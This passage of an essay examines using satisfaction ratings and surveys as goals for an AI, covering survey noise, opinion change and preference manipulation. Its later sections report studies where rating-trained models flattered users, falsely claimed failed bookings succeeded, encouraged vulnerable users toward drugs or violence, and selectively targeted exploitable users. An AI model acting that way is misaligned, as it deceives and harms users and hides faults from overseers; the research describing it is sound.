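Other research mostly links satisfaction to good care. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a review of 55 studies, 77 per cent of which linked better patient experience to safer or more effective care. A study described in the Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* found lower death rates at hospitals where patients gave higher scores. The evidence therefore does not show that satisfying patients makes them more likely to die. It also gives little reason to use satisfaction in place of measures of health, because almost all of these studies compare people or hospitals without random assignment.

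### Students' ratings of their teachers

Random assignment makes the evidence from teaching stronger. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 students at the United States Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigned students to professors at random in its compulsory courses, so good students could not seek out particular teachers. Everyone in a course had the same syllabus and exams. In mathematics, professors shared the marking by question, so a generous marker could not favour their own class. Students then had to take more advanced courses that built on the first, whether or not the first had gone well.

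Students gave higher ratings to professors whose classes did well in the introductory course. But those classes tended to do worse in later courses, and higher ratings were associated with lower later achievement. The introductory calculus professor whose students performed worst in later courses ranked sixth in student ratings. Less experienced teachers without doctorates got better results in the first course and worse ones afterwards. Carrell and West suggest that some professors concentrate on exam material, which raises marks in that course but leaves students with less lasting knowledge.

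Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to teachers at random. An older review of 41 studies, *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and achievement and concluded that ratings were a valid measure of teaching. That result is consistent with the later ones because it concerned achievement in the same course, where Carrell and West also found a positive relationship.

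Later exam results are not the same as welfare, and some students may reasonably prefer a pleasant course to a deep knowledge of calculus, but most take the introductory course partly to prepare for later ones. At the end of term they cannot yet know how well it has prepared them, so an AI that taught for high ratings would learn nothing from difficulties that appeared a year later. Surveys of students' satisfaction with life over many years might eventually reflect those difficulties, but the AI would then have to trace a small fall in satisfaction to one course among dozens.

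### Satisfaction as a public goal

In *A happy choice* (2020), the economists Paul Frijters, Andrew Clark, Christian Krekel and Richard Layard accept that satisfaction is an imperfect measure but argue that it is still the best goal for governments. They favour measuring well-being by people's own evaluations of their lives, partly because this respects citizens as political agents.

The case for treating reported satisfaction as welfare looks stronger beside the alternatives. National income rises when people spend money repairing flood damage. Willingness to pay gives more influence to people with more money. An objective list needs someone to choose both the items and their weights. The United Nations' Human Development Index gives equal weight to health, education and income, though people may not value them equally. A question about life satisfaction lets each person decide what matters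 and how much. Layard also argues that happiness needs no further justification. We can explain why health or freedom matters by saying that people are unhappy without it, but it would be odd to ask why unhappiness matters.

The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being uses a unit called the *WELLBY*, a change of one point on the 0–10 life satisfaction scale for one person for one year. The Treasury values each WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices. A scheme that raised the satisfaction of 1,000 people by 0.2 points for two years would produce 400 WELLBYs, worth £5.2 million. Officials can compare that figure with the scheme's cost, but they use it alongside other evidence.

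Because WELLBYs include time, a hospital that pleased its patients but shortened their lives would score lower for the missing years. But someone has to choose the zero point, the satisfaction score at which a year of life adds nothing. If it is 0, a year at 8 is worth 8 WELLBYs, and if it is 2, as Frijters and Krekel have suggested, that year is worth 6. A lower zero point gives more weight to lengthening lives relative to making them more satisfying, and the satisfaction scores do not show which zero point is right.

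A government that maximises reported satisfaction relies on people's own judgement of how their lives are going, but it may override their judgement of what to do. For example, if someone chooses a better-paid job over one that allows more sleep, despite expecting more sleep to make them happier, the government would favour the job they turned down because they predicted it would make them happier.

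Even so, satisfaction seems a reasonable guide for a government choosing between, say, a mental health service and a new road. An ordinary policy that makes people more satisfied will usually make their lives better, and officials, courts and voters can object when it does not.

### Maximising with more power

A powerful AI would search far more policies than a government does, but that need not be harmful. Suppose each policy's effect on reported satisfaction is its effect on welfare plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The policy that raises satisfaction most will then, on average, raise welfare by half as much. This is true of the best policy out of ten and the best out of a million, so a wider search still increases welfare on average.

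The result is different if a few options have very large errors. Suppose one policy in 10,000 makes people extremely satisfied without improving their lives, perhaps by supplying a drug that leaves them content with anything. Suppose also that such policies score higher than all others. A government that considers ten policies has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one. An AI that considers 100,000 is almost certain to find one and choose it. More accurate surveys would not prevent this, because people's satisfaction really would rise. A hedonist might welcome the drug if it also made people feel good, but someone who holds a desire theory or an objective-list theory would not.

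So the comparison with other public goals does not justify making satisfaction a powerful AI's only objective. Those goals would also be dangerous if an AI pursued any one of them exclusively. For example, an AI that maximised only life expectancy might forbid anything risky. The Treasury's approach protects people partly because it treats satisfaction as one consideration among several.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that combined preferences may not track welfare, and that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A medical AI would then have to care for patients as a good doctor does, and satisfaction scores would be one sign of whether it was succeeding. The town's AI could use the scores to find districts that need help, while a separate standard would require it to keep every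 flat fit to live in. The residents would first have to agree on what counts as fit and how much they would pay for it.

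## Changing majorities and changed minds

Residents who agree this year on what makes a flat fit to live in may disagree next year. An AI that asks them again has to work out why the result changed. Suppose 45 per cent of residents back plan B in one survey and 52 per cent in the next. The rise may be *noise*, meaning that the answers varied although nobody's view changed. Opinion may have *drifted*, as it does when older residents die and younger ones with other views replace them. The residents may be reacting to what the AI has just done with their money. Or they may have reconsidered and changed their minds for reasons they would defend.

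The AI should ignore noise, and considered change is the main reason for asking again. The survey totals look the same in either case.

### Different answers to the same question

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people change their answers to moral questions. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The researchers described each patient by eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, spread over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

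On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. This *response instability* was lowest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and higher when the features were more evenly balanced. People were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they would find a pair difficult.

The researchers then fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Many people came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they really thought, or they may have been tired and looking for a short cut. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

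Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as more time passed after training. An AI that learned these people's views only once would therefore start to become less accurate within days. The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions, so doctors who allocate real kidneys might make more stable choices.

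An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), used ten sessions with far fewer people. It measured the stability of each person's answers but not of the group's combined judgement. Individual answers can change a great deal while the group's judgement stays stable, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

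### Do people have opinions to report?

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse explained such changes by arguing that many people had no real opinion on policy questions and answered more or less at random. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. Converse had followed the same American voters for four years and found that, on a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side two years later, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

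His best evidence was that people's answers from four years earlier predicted their current answers as well as those from two years earlier did. If their views had been drifting, the older answers should have been worse predictors. The result is what we would expect if some people never changed their view and the rest guessed each time. An AI could apply the same test to its own surveys. If agreement keeps falling as the gap between surveys grows, some of the change is probably real.

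Agreement between two surveys cannot show how many people are guessing. The figure of 13 in 20 fits a public in which 30 per cent have fixed views and 70 per cent toss a coin, but it would fit equally well if everyone had a fixed view and gave the wrong answer 23 per cent of the time. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 for something like the second explanation, blaming vague questions for the errors. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder (2008) supported him by showing that opinions look much more stable when researchers average several questions on the same subject. If this *measurement-error* reply is right, an AI can recover what people think by asking more and better questions, but if Converse is right, many people have no opinion to recover.

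Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, point out that averaging reduces randomness from any source, including guessing. They used a survey that asked 475 Americans four economic questions in 1972 and again in 1976. The correlation between answers in the two years was 0.43 on average for a single question and 0.61 for all four together. But it was 0.88 among people who could say which presidential candidate was further to the left on every question, and 0.36 among people who could not do so on any of them. From this and similar surveys, Freeder and colleagues estimate that only about 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

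Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that neither explanation is sufficient. They asked people the same two-way question twice in one survey, a few questions apart, so nothing relevant could have changed. Across 53 surveys, 23 per cent of people gave different answers. This is about what we would see if each answer had a 13 per cent chance of differing from the person's usual one, which is in the middle of Keswani's range. Better wording made no clear difference. Jenke and King argue that human choice is partly random, even when people have real preferences. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* (2026) describes an experiment in which Jenke and King told people that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice. When asked to choose four times, 45 per cent passed over A at least once.

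These findings are compatible, because Jenke and King studied changes within minutes and Freeder and colleagues studied changes over years. Some instability is momentary randomness, which an AI can average out. The rest comes from people with weakly held opinions, and the AI should not treat their latest answers as instructions. It could let them say they have no view. It could also ask its most important question twice in each survey to measure the noise, as Jenke and King recommend. Giving people time to think could help too. In one of Jenke and King's experiments, according to PPC Land, instability fell from nearly 50 per cent to 26 per cent when people had six seconds to answer instead of two.

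### How noise can reverse a majority

Suppose that 52 per cent of a large population support a plan and 48 per cent oppose it, and that each person has a one-in-ten chance of giving the opposite answer. On average, the share who say they support the plan is

0.52 × 0.9 + 0.48 × 0.1 = 0.516.

The supporters' lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, because the larger side has more people who can answer wrongly. If the AI surveys a random sample of 1,000 people, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in the result, is

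√(0.516 × 0.484 / 1,000) = 0.0158.

Support is on average 1.6 points above one-half, and chance typically moves it by about the same amount. The wrong side therefore comes out ahead in about 16 per cent of surveys. Two consecutive surveys point in different directions if exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of

2 × 0.156 × 0.844 = 0.263.

So about a quarter of pairs of consecutive surveys show different sides ahead, although nobody has changed their mind. Most of these differences come from sampling. Even if everyone answered correctly, 10 per cent of surveys would show the wrong side ahead.

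A larger sample solves this problem only if both sides are equally likely to answer wrongly. If 10 per cent of supporters but only 5 per cent of opponents give the wrong answer, measured support averages 49.2 per cent. The AI would then become more confident in the wrong majority as it surveyed more people.

### Two majorities that really changed

In June 2016, the United Kingdom voted by 52 to 48 per cent to leave the European Union. Five weeks later, 46 per cent of people told the polling company YouGov that this was the right decision and 42 per cent that it was wrong. According to YouGov's *What do Britons think of Brexit, 10 years since the referendum?* (2026), only 30 per cent thought it right and 57 per cent thought it wrong by the tenth anniversary, a change too large and lasting for noise to explain.

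In *Will support for Brexit become extinct?*, Frese, Härkönen and Hix (2022) estimate that about 35 per cent of the fall in support for Brexit between 2016 and 2022 came from older voters dying and younger ones replacing them, rather than from people changing their minds. To estimate this, they held each generation's views fixed and varied only the generations' sizes.

Peter Kellner, a former president of YouGov, made a similar estimate in Encompass' *The UK and closer ties with the EU*, in millions of voters:

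| | Remain or rejoin | Leave or stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in 2016 | 16.1 | 17.4 |
| Voters who have since died | −1.8 | −3.2 |
| New voters | +2.5 | +0.5 |
| Remain voters who now want to stay out | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| Leave voters who now want to rejoin | +4.1 | −4.1 |
| Total in 2025 | 19.8 | 11.7 |

The deaths and the new voters alone put remaining ahead by 16.8 million to 14.7 million, so the majority would have changed even if every surviving voter had kept the same view.

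An AI should not take regret about Brexit as an instruction to reverse it, because regret about a past choice is weak evidence of what people want next. In September 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 59 per cent of people supported rejoining the EU and 32 per cent opposed it. But when YouGov asked earlier in the year about rejoining without the United Kingdom's old exemptions, such as keeping the pound, only 35 per cent were in favour and 43 per cent against. *Ten years after the Brexit referendum* (Kellner, 2026) suggests that many people who say they want to rejoin would like to return to the position before 2016, which may not be on offer.

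American opinion on same-sex marriage changed even more. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought the law should recognise such marriages rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 65 per cent by May 2026. The margin of error is 4 points, so no single year's fall is clear, but three falls in a row are probably not due to chance. Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026) reports that support among Republicans fell from 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022 to 37 per cent.

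Support rose unevenly. It first passed one-half in May 2011, at 53 per cent, but by December the two sides were level at 48. It reached 50 per cent in May 2012 and 53 per cent again that November. An AI that required a majority in the latest poll would have recognised these marriages in May 2011, stopped in December and started again the following November. Couples could not have planned their lives around such a law, even though support was rising over the period as a whole.

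In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues use gay rights as an example of a *cultural shift*, in which opinion moves the same way for decades. People changing their minds and younger generations replacing older ones both push opinion in that direction. An AI that detects such a trend has good reason to follow it, but not to assume it will continue. The recent fall in support among Republicans could be a pause, or the issue could be turning into an ordinary party dispute, where opinion follows a different pattern.

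### The thermostat

On many issues, support for a policy falls once people get it. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. If P\* is the amount of a policy that people want and P is the amount they have, their demand for more is

R = P\* − P.

Demand can therefore fall because people want less than they used to or because they have been given more.

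Wlezien tested this on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the share who said "too much" from the share who said "too little", and compared changes in the result with changes in the money that Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. When Congress approved more for defence, demand for more defence spending fell. He found the same pattern for a group of five social programmes.

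Few voters follow the budget closely, which this seems to require. But Atkinson and colleagues suggest that people infer the direction of policy from the president's party, expecting spending to rise under a Democrat and fall under a Republican. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argue that news coverage also gives people a good enough signal of where policy is heading, and the public as a whole responds to it.

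American opinion on immigration may be a recent example. The share of Americans who wanted less immigration fell from 55 per cent in June 2024 to 30 per cent a year later and 29 per cent in June 2026, according to Gallup (2026). Gallup noted in 2025 that illegal immigration had dropped sharply in the meantime. Some people may also have disliked the new government's methods, so the fall does not show how much immigration Americans want.

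The thermostatic model fits quantities such as spending better than one-off decisions. If it applied to Brexit, support for leaving should have fallen as soon as the UK left the EU in January 2020, but YouGov found that support briefly recovered.

An AI that followed each poll could turn this healthy feedback into a permanent swing. Suppose residents want the town to spend £100 a head on parks, and it has been spending £80. The AI's surveys measure the gap exactly, but the results arrive late, so each year's budget relies on a survey from two years before. The AI corrects the whole gap every time:

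| Year | Spending last year | Gap in the latest survey | New spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £80 | +£20 | £100 |
| 2 | £100 | +£20 | £120 |
| 3 | £120 | £0 | £120 |
| 4 | £120 | −£20 | £100 |
| 5 | £100 | −£20 | £80 |
| 6 | £80 | £0 | £80 |

In year 2, the AI raises spending again because the survey still describes the year when the town spent £80. After year 6, the cycle repeats, and spending never settles. The residents have wanted £100 throughout, and every answer was accurate.

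If the AI corrected only a quarter of the gap each time, spending would rise to £85, £90, £93.75 and £96.25, and approach £100 without overshooting. The AI could also add the reported gap to what the town was spending when people answered, which in this example would always give £100. Real surveys are less exact, because people who answer "too little" don't say how much more they want spent, and Wlezien thinks it would be absurd to suppose that they have specific amounts in mind, so small steps are safer. The AI should also check what people were reacting to before concluding that they like parks less than they did.

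### How quickly to follow

In the 52-to-48 example, an AI that surveyed 1,000 people every month and switched policy whenever the lead changed would switch about three times a year, even if nobody changed their mind. If it averaged the last four surveys, the chance of seeing the wrong side ahead would fall from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent. With 12 surveys, the chance would be close to zero. But if support fell to 48 per cent overnight, a 12-month average would take more than six months to show it, and the new majority would live under a policy it opposed until then.

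Asking more often also wears people out. In the kidney study, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions, although the researchers paid them. Those who keep answering may differ from those who stop.

The AI could instead keep a policy until some larger share, say 55 per cent, answered against it. This would prevent almost all the needless switches, but it could also keep a policy that most people opposed. If 53 per cent of people opposed the policy and one answer in ten was wrong, only about one survey in 20 would reach the threshold.

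A *supermajority* rule, which requires more than a simple majority to approve a change, makes most sense when the change is hard to undo. Suppose the town could build on a park, and that 52 residents would each gain 1 point a year while the other 48 would each lose 1 point. The town would gain 4 points a year overall. But there is some chance, *q*, that by next year opinion will shift to 40 in favour and 60 against, and stay there. The town would then lose 20 points a year from having built on the park, and nobody could restore it.

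Over 20 years, building now brings 4 points in the first year and, on average, 4(1 − *q*) − 20*q* in each of the other 19. Waiting a year brings nothing at first, but the AI can then build only if people still want it, which is worth 4(1 − *q*) a year on average. The advantage of building now is

4 − 380*q*,

so waiting is better if the chance of a lasting reversal is above about 1 per cent. The example assumes that a point means the same for everyone and that a year is long enough to find out. It still shows why a bare majority is a poor reason to do something permanent. A majority in two surveys a year apart, or a supermajority, would be better evidence that support will last.

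Supermajority rules can harm people by letting a minority block change. If American law had required 60 per cent support in Gallup's poll to recognise same-sex marriages, a minority would have kept couples from marrying until 2015, although a majority first supported recognition in 2011. Delay can also cause irreversible damage, as when a historic building collapses while a town argues about it. The higher threshold should therefore apply to whichever option closes off more choices, which is not always the new one.

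A large majority does not always last. King's College London's *The Brexit vote 10 years on* (2026) reports that in 2016, 66 per cent of people thought the prime minister was right to hold the referendum, but only 43 per cent think so now.

### Earlier, present and later selves

The calculation about the park counted what residents will want next year as much as what they want now. Many people would accept that, but it is less clear whether the AI should also count what residents wanted in the past.

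In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit supposes that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet, but has since lost the desire. Some desires lapse because they were always conditional. Someone who plans to swim this evening usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But the young Parfit wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting it. Even so, most people would say that the older Parfit has no reason to start writing poems to please his former self.

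Parfit used the example against the view that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of life. If fulfilling a person's desire is good for them no matter when they have it, the poet's old wish should still count. Anyone who denies that the wish counts accepts that it matters when a person has a desire, which makes it harder to insist that people must care about their future desires as much as their present ones.

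An AI that always followed present desires would have the opposite problem. In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document that gives the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. When he does ask, in middle age, many people feel that she should keep her promise, although the older man has to live with the result.

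Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes counting all of a person's selves. He treats them like members of a group and gives an option the weighted average of the values that they place on it:

U = w₁ × (past value) + w₂ × (present value) + w₃ × (future value),

where the weights add up to 1. Suppose Ann once preferred plan A to plan B by 6 points. She now prefers B by 4 points and expects to prefer it by 1 point when she is old. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, B leads by 1.1 points. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, A leads by 0.6. Pettigrew does not think that reason requires any one set of weights. People may, for example, give more to selves with whom they have more in common.

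That freedom suits a person making their own choices, but it is awkward when an AI chooses for someone else, because the AI could justify either plan by picking the weights. The method also needs a common unit for Ann's points at different ages, and people can change how they use a scale over time, as Sam the tennis player did. Counting future selves creates another problem if the AI can influence what they will want.

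A more basic objection concerns people who now think their earlier view was wrong. Someone who used to oppose same-sex marriage out of prejudice, and is ashamed of it, would not want an AI to give the old opinion even a small weight. Counting old opinions could also have a large effect on policy. If an AI had given equal weight to every survey in Gallup's main series since 1996, supporters would not have overtaken opponents until about 2018, seven years after the first majority in favor. Pettigrew could reply that such a person may give that former self little or no weight. But then the present self is deciding which past selves count, and the method comes closer to following present preferences.

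For most decisions, present preferences seem the best default, because the person who holds them can explain them and object if the AI gets them wrong. Earlier preferences deserve more weight when someone deliberately committed themselves, as the nobleman did, or when other people have relied on what they said. Predicted preferences matter most when the choice is permanent. If a change of mind seems to come from tiredness, the AI can ask again another day. If the person gives a reason for the change and still holds the new view months later, the AI should accept it.

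### When the voters themselves change

An electorate can change its view because some members die and others replace them, which is different from one person changing their mind. Parfit gave up wanting to be a poet as he got older, but voters who supported Brexit until they died never stopped wanting it, and many of them presumably wanted it to last after their deaths.

In *An anti-Brexit majority of eight million*, Kellner (2025) objects to letting the votes of the dead count for more than the views of the young. Even if we count the two groups equally, by adding the dead back to his 2025 totals with the votes they cast in 2016, rejoining still leads by 21.6 million to 14.9 million.

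A rule that kept counting the dead would generally give the living less and less say. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that the dead should have no such power over the living. Using mortality tables, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and concluded that every law should expire after that period. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that benefit later generations, who can fairly be asked to share the cost. He also warned that if all laws expired together, nobody's property would be secure. An AI could adopt a milder version of Jefferson's rule by asking people about old decisions again at fixed intervals, while leaving each decision in force until people choose to change it.

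The AI could also forecast how a majority will change. Kellner's figures imply that deaths and new voters alone moved the balance by 3.4 million votes in nine years. At a steady rate, that shift would have erased Leave's 1.3 million majority in late 2019, just before the country left. A forecaster in 2016 could have predicted this from the difference between age groups. But the forecast would have been a weak reason to ignore the vote, because people's views can change as they age, and the voters of 2016 also had to live with the result. It would have been a better reason to prefer a form of departure that later voters could reverse more easily.

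The same issue is harder to resolve for people not yet born. No survey can reach them, and their preferences will depend partly on the world they grow up in. Parfit pointed out that even their identities depend on what we do. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, different people will exist than would have without it. There is therefore no single group of future residents whose choices the AI could try to predict, because each plan would produce a different group. Future residents could also outnumber the living many times over, so if everyone counted equally, the AI's guesses about them could outweigh everything that present residents said.

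An AI can be confident about some of the interests of today's children, such as clean water and a safe climate, without knowing their opinions. It has little evidence about what their tastes will be, so it is sensible to leave them a choice on those matters. For example, if a town leased its park to a developer for ten years instead of selling it, and required the developer to keep the trees, those children could decide what to do with the park next.

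## When the system changes the answers it learns from

By the time those children can vote, the AI will have spent years deciding which parks, buses and libraries they grow up with, so it will have partly shaped their views. It will also have shaped, to a lesser degree, the views of the adults who answer its surveys every year.

If designers judge the AI by future votes or ratings, it can raise its score by influencing how people answer. Suppose residents rate the town's services at 6.0 out of 10, and the AI can do one of three things. Mending the roads would raise next year's average to 6.4. Opening the survey with questions about the town's successes would raise it to 6.5, although nothing in the town would improve. Sending residents messages for a year to persuade them to care less about roads would raise it to 6.7. An AI that maximises the rating would send the messages. Nobody has to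 program it to manipulate people if it can learn from its training which actions raise the rating.

An objective has an *influence incentive* when changing people's preferences is part of the best way to score well on it. Majority voting can create one. In the budget example, C beats A by 65 to 35. If the AI persuaded 16 of B's supporters to rank A above C, A would beat C by 51 to 49. Since A already beats B, the cycle would disappear, and the AI could truthfully report that a majority preferred A to each of the other plans. To get the same result, the AI would have to persuade 18 people for B or 19 for C. If everyone were equally easy to persuade, A would win because it required persuading the fewest people.

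### Pleasing the rater

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

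User ratings were part of the cause. In a passage highlighted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), OpenAI explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, adds that this reward weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had felt that the model was slightly "off", but users in trials rated it well, and the company released it. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI had made several changes at once and thought that their combination may have caused the problem, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed on their own. Users complained within days about a model that had rated well in trials, which shows that good ratings can hide a fault.

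Later experiments isolated the effect of flattery. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models approved of what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering responses about personal conflicts left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Participants still rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

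Flattery can also change opinions. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political topics. People preferred the chatbots that agreed with them, and a short conversation with one made their views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. An AI trained to please people could therefore strengthen the opinions it was meant to measure.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers repeatedly train a model on ratings. The researchers started with a small language model from Meta that already behaved safely. Other language models played the users and rated its responses. The researchers trained the model on the highest-rated and lowest-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

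In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They gave poor ratings when they heard about the failure, so the model learned to say that it had made the booking. In another, users resembling therapy patients wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and the model learned to encourage them. In a third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model learned to leave out the dangers.

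The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A satisfaction survey would not reveal this harm. If the 2 per cent each raised their rating by 4 points, the average would rise by 0.08, which looks like a small improvement.

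Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed most of the harm. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to change how the model treated vulnerable users. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying and tried to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

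No real users took part, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward bad behaviour. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to find users who reward manipulation, but not how common such users are. Real users could also reward manipulation if they judge a response before its effects appear, as students do when they rate a course.

### A model of preferences that change

Most methods for training an AI assume that a person's preferences stay the same. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model divides time into steps, and each step *t* works like this:

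1. The world is in a state *s*ₜ, and the person has preferences θₜ. The symbol θ covers everything that affects how the person judges things, including beliefs and moods.
2. The AI takes an action *a*ₜ.
3. The world moves to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁ and the person to new preferences θₜ₊₁. The probabilities depend on the current state, the current preferences and the action, so the AI can change the person as well as the world.
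4. The step receives a score, R_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁), which depends on whose preferences θ we use to judge it.

In the standard model, each step has one score, and the best behaviour is the one with the highest expected total. When preferences can change, the same step can have one score by the preferences a person has today and another by those they will have tomorrow. If one way of behaving is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have, the AI can adopt it. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the situation *normatively ambiguous*, because no single behaviour is best until someone decides which set of preferences counts.

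Better surveys would not remove this ambiguity, because the AI in the model already knows every set of preferences and how each action would change them, much as the town's AI knows every resident's ranking.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he scores doing nothing at 0 and being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at +100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his original view. Now suppose the AI adds up the scores that Bob gives at the time:

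| Step | Bob's preferences at the start of the step | Score for showing a theory | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Believer | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Believer | +100 | +100 |
| 10 | Believer | +100 | +800 |

After *n* steps, the total is 100(*n* − 2), so showing the theories ties with doing nothing over two steps and scores higher over three or more. The AI therefore turns Bob into a believer, although ten steps of this are worth −1,000 by his original preferences.

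Someone might object that the scores were chosen to produce this result, and that if Bob really dreads becoming a believer, he should score the first step at −10,000. Carroll and colleagues reply that the believer could then raise his own scores to make sure the change happens, and the original Bob could lower his again. Bob's two selves would be voting strategically against each other, with no natural place to stop. Adding their scores also assumes that a point means the same to both.

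The result does not depend on the exact numbers. If changing someone's preferences loses *c* points once and gains *g* points at every later step, the change raises the total score when there are more than *c*/*g* later steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two sets of preferences and a change that cannot be undone. In these cases, an AI that plans far enough ahead will make the change whenever the long-run average score is higher afterward.

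Having the AI plan over a shorter period removes some of its incentives to influence people but leaves others. A news service that considers only the next click will choose a misleading headline, because the loss of trust comes later. Planning over a longer period would count that loss, and YouTube experimented with this partly for that reason. But it also gives the system an incentive to change people slowly, such as by building up an addiction.

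### Whose judgement should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose preferences they use to score the AI's actions. The last column gives the result for Bob when he starts with his original preferences.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each action | What it permits or rules out | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that moment | Permits any change that pays for itself later | Becomes a believer if there are at least three steps |
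| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Permits any change he ends up approving of | Becomes a believer, even with one step |
| Initial reward | Those he had at the start | Rules out following a later change of mind | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Rules out appealing to preferences the AI created, but permits some influence as a side effect | Left alone |
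| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at that moment | Rules out any change in how his preferences develop, even a helpful one | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, for one step only | Rules out long plans, but permits influence that pays at once | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Permits whatever serves that set | Depends on the designers |
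| Unambiguous desirability | Every set he could come to have | Rules out anything that any of them rates below doing nothing | Left alone |

A video recommendation service that maximises clicks over time is close to real-time reward. RLHF is closer to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what humanity would want if it knew more is a form of privileged reward, because it picks out one idealised set of preferences.

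Hibbard's repaired design uses something like initial reward, so the machine gains nothing directly by making people easier to please. But suppose Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the AI first learns his preferences. The AI will keep showing them to him, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might keep endorsing habits the patient would otherwise have come to question.

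Maximizing initial reward can also lead an AI to change the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In a version of Parfit's example, a man wants above all to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An AI that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though each step then scores −10 by his new preferences. The natural shifts objective leads to the same result, because without the AI he would still want to be a poet.

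### Why asking again may not help

Hibbard's design also relearns people's values periodically, but this may not prevent lock-in. If the AI has spent the year showing Bob conspiracy theories because he asked for them, he will sincerely ask for more at the next survey and the AI will comply, so he never gets the chance to lose interest.

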